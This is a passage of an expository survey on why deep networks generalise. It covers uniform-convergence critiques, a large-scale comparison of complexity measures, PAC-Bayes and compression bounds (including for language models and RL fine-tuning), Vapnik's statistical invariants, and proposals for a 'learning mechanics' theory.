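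Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how test error, weight norms and a generalisation bound changed with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, and stopped training each network once it classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as m⁻⁰·⁴³, so ten times as many examples cut it to a little over a third. But the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms rose about in proportion to m, and the bound, which includes this product, rose at least as fast as m⁰·⁶⁸, so ten times as many examples made it nearly five times as large.

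A bound that is too large by a constant factor might still capture the cause of good generalisation, but one that rises while the test error falls is harder to defend. The VC bound at least falls as examples accumulate. However, Nagarajan and Kolter found that the margin bounds rose when the network adjusted its weights after each example. The bounds behaved better when each adjustment averaged over a larger batch, so the failure depends partly on how the network is trained.

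### Forty measures on thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared some 40 measures of complexity on the same networks. They chose seven settings, including depth, width, weight decay and learning rate, gave each three values, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Including repeats and a second set of images, they trained more than 10,000 networks. Almost all the networks classified over 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap between training and test error varied mostly because test error varied.

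They scored each measure on pairs of networks, subtracting the share of pairs it ordered wrongly from the share it ordered correctly. A score of 1 means a higher value of the measure always went with a larger gap, and 0 is no better than chance. They also calculated a controlled score from pairs that differed in only one setting, averaged over the seven settings. This makes it harder for a measure to score well by tracking a single setting such as depth.

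| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of weights from starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Narrowness of margin | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, relative to size of weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

VC dimension tended to rank networks in the wrong order, mainly because deeper networks have a higher VC dimension but generalised better. The spectral bound did even worse, with a score of −0.54, which means that it ordered about 77% of pairs wrongly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, may be part of the reason, because it usually improved generalisation but increased the norms of the weights.

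The results are compatible with the broader idea that the size of the weights matters, because the path norm also measures their size and did moderately well. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output and combines the products, so a large weight counts for little if the weights after it are small. The margin alone was only weakly informative.

The best measure in the table derives from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's flat minima. It measures how far the weights can change, in proportion to their size, before the training error reaches 10%. This scaling reduces the old problem that flatness depends on the units used for the weights. On the controlled score, the measure beat an artificial baseline made by adding random noise of about two percentage points to each network's true gap.

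Jiang and colleagues warned that a correlation may not reveal a cause, since one setting could change both the measure and the test error. They also used only small convolutional networks and two image datasets. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applied a stricter test, checking whether a measure works across different conditions, not just on average. It compared 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of experiments. Most predicted the effect of a larger training set, but none reliably predicted the effects of changing width and depth. Some PAC-Bayes measures worked in a large fraction of the conditions.

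### A limit on uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter later argued that the problem is uniform convergence, the method of proof that VC and margin bounds share. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, training and test error are close for every rule in a class at once. The standard way to improve such a bound is to shrink the class. They built examples in which the bound is nearly useless even for the smallest class that could work, which contains only the rules that training produces.

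In the simplest example, each input has a few numbers that carry the signal and a very large number, D, that are pure noise. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one training step. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score in the direction of the correct label. The noise adds a random amount whose typical size is 32√(m/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times the number of training examples, m. At that ratio, the classifier mislabels about one new example in 26,000.

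On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights include a copy of that example's noise, and the total is about 36. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, without changing the signal or the labels, changes the noise's contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

The altered training set was just as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetrical around zero. A uniform bound must hold for nearly every training set, paired with any rule that training might produce from any of these sets. It must therefore hold for this classifier on the altered set, where the classifier's error is 100% but its test error is almost zero, so the bound on the gap between the two errors cannot be much below 100%.

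Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network got all of the moved points wrong. They suggested that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny distortions around the training examples, and that these distortions rarely affect new cases.

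The proof has an important limitation, which they acknowledge. It relies on a case where the error on the sample is far higher than the test error, but a guarantee only has to rule out a test error far above the training error. The argument therefore does not apply to a bound that limits the gap only in that second direction. They replied that nearly all existing methods bound the gap in both directions, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, give nearly vacuous results in their examples. Their examples also lack explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

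Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, avoided the problem by studying a substitute for the trained classifier. In the linear example, the substitute could be the same classifier with the noise weights set to zero. It belongs to a small class, so uniform convergence gives a good bound on its error. The original classifier's test error exceeds the substitute's by at most the share of new cases on which the two disagree, which is tiny here.

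The reply defends uniform convergence as one step of an explanation. The other step is to show that the discarded part of the classifier is harmless on new data, which requires knowledge of the data or the training method. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the related point that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning every problem in a class, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory implies, and still be unable to explain how one algorithm succeeds on one source of data.

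### Bounds with usable numbers

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. After ordinary training, they searched for a Gaussian distribution of weights around the solution that made the bound from McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorem as low as possible. For networks trained to tell the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bounds on test error were between 16% and 22%, while the measured error was about 3%. With random labels the same method gave a vacuous bound. Unlike VC dimension, it therefore distinguished a network that had learned from one that had memorised.

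Another approach compresses the trained network and counts the bits. If the compressed file has C bits in a code fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

This is McAllester's bound for a list of rules, where shorter files have a higher prior probability. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 10 percentage points to the training error if the file has about 1,400 bits. The weights of the Inception network in Zhang's experiment take up about 53 million bits at the usual precision, so they would have to be compressed by a factor of nearly 40,000 to reach that size, without the network losing much accuracy.

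Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. They used part of the training data to choose the prior, which is valid if the bound is calculated from only the remaining examples. Wilson also reports that some recent bounds become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can compress to smaller files after training.

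Generalisation bounds for language models usually limit the average number of bits the model needs to encode the next word or piece of a word, where fewer bits mean better predictions. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal activity.

| Model | Calibration examples | Measured bits | Bound | Random guessing |
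|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Three of the four bounds beat random guessing, but they are weak. GPT-2's measured 7.37 bits correspond to choosing among about 165 equally likely continuations, while the bound of 14.84 bits corresponds to about 29,000, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. These results are evidence that the method can give a valid number, but they explain little of the model's skill.

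The bounds are much tighter for small changes to a model that already works. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The bound depends on the length of the final description, however it was found. So they first trained a "teacher" version freely, then trained a "student" to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers, and finally rounded each of those numbers to one of five values.

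They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems each. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's by 9–51%. For mathematics, the size of their penalty implies that the student's changes fit into roughly 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. Because of the compression, the students kept only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. When they fine-tuned the same model by a standard method, without the extreme compression, the bounds were vacuous.

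These guarantees are very tight, but they cover only the last stage of learning. The bound takes the original model as given, so it does not count the billions of weights that hold most of the model's knowledge. The theorem also requires the original model to be independent of the training problems, which is hard to check because its earlier training may have included publicly available problems. As Zhu and colleagues say, the guarantee also fails if the problems the model is later used on come from a different source than the training problems.

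*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies the same reasoning to prompts, the written instructions that people give a language model. If every sequence of 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 is equally likely beforehand, a prompt takes 312 bits to specify, and the bound from 100 examples adds more than 100 percentage points. With a prior that favours ordinary sentences, a prompt might need only 60 bits, and the bound would add 47 points. The language model and the examples are the same in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the better prior.

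### Old theory or new

Wilson concludes from results like these that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. In Wilson's view, VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the fat-shattering dimension fail because they penalise the size of the whole class of functions. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds succeed because they depend on how likely the chosen function is or how short its description is. Structural risk minimisation also favours simpler functions, but Wilson considers it narrower because people used it to choose a model of limited flexibility. On this account, the part of the theory that survives is closer to Chervonenkis's argument of 1963, with unequal shares for the rules on the list, than to the VC dimension that made the theory famous.

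Wilson also doubts that the training method is the main reason networks generalise. One piece of evidence comes from "guess and check" experiments, in which researchers draw weights at random until a network fits its training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Physicists around 1990 had studied networks picked in the same way, at random from all those that fit the data. Guess and check is far too slow for ordinary tasks, so this evidence comes from small problems and may not extend to large ones.

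Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the use of "simple" in newer explanations of generalisation. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions and hold without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer explanations, training picks a simple function from a huge class, where "simple" may mean smooth, small in norm or short to describe. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that connects a single function's simplicity to good prediction as the classical theorems do for a class. Calling this preference for simple functions Occam's razor therefore hides an assumption about the data.

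The objection is strong against the argument that a smooth function must generalise, but weaker against compression bounds. These hold for any code fixed in advance, so a network that such a code compresses to 1,400 bits has a guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that one of Wilson's theorems is essentially a form of structural risk minimisation. But they are right that the bound is small only if the code suits the problem. No theorem explains why networks trained on photographs are so compressible. Part of the reason may be that the way people collect and label data leaves simple patterns for a machine to find.

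Vapnik's own later work also tries to bring in knowledge of the particular problem. In *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, published in 2019, Vapnik and Rauf Izmailov proposed learning with "statistical invariants". The user chooses functions ψ(x), called predicates, that measure some meaningful property of an input. The learned function f must then satisfy

Σ ψ(xᵢ)f(xᵢ) = Σ ψ(xᵢ)yᵢ

over the training examples, where yᵢ is 1 or 0 and f(xᵢ) estimates the probability that the label is 1.

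If ψ is always 1, the condition requires the predicted number of positive cases to match the actual number. If ψ measures how symmetrical an image is, the condition requires the total symmetry of the images that f assigns to a digit to match the total for the images that really show it. Each predicate excludes functions that might otherwise fit, so a well-chosen one can replace many examples. The learner then applies the usual capacity control to the remaining functions. Vapnik had earlier claimed that only the fit and the capacity of the class matter, and predicates add a way to choose the class. He thinks finding good predicates is the part that requires intelligence, and has given no general method for doing so. Deep networks instead learn useful features from the data, but need many more examples.

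Other researchers want a different kind of theory. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) finds that classical theory often fails to explain how large networks behave in practice, though it grants that the theory gives valuable worst-case guarantees. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe how a network changes during training, the way physics describes the motion of a body. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous limits on the worst case. They point to two kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and laws that relate a network's performance to its size and the amount of data it is trained on.

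Simon and colleagues disagree with Wilson more about what an explanation should do than about the facts. A compression bound requires a trained network, so an engineer can use it to certify a result but not to decide beforehand how wide to make the network or how fast to train it. Learning mechanics is meant to answer such questions, though Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

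In one of the best-understood cases, a very wide network under certain conditions changes so little during training that it behaves like a kernel machine of the 1990s, with a fixed kernel. Mathematicians can analyse this case in detail, but it leaves out the ability that Wilson thinks most distinguishes neural networks, which is learning their own measure of similarity from the data. For example, a network that estimates which way a face is turned can learn to treat two different faces at the same angle as alike, even though their pixels differ greatly. Simon and colleagues therefore distinguish "lazy" training, in which the kernel stays fixed, from "rich" training, in which it changes, and a full theory would have to cover both.
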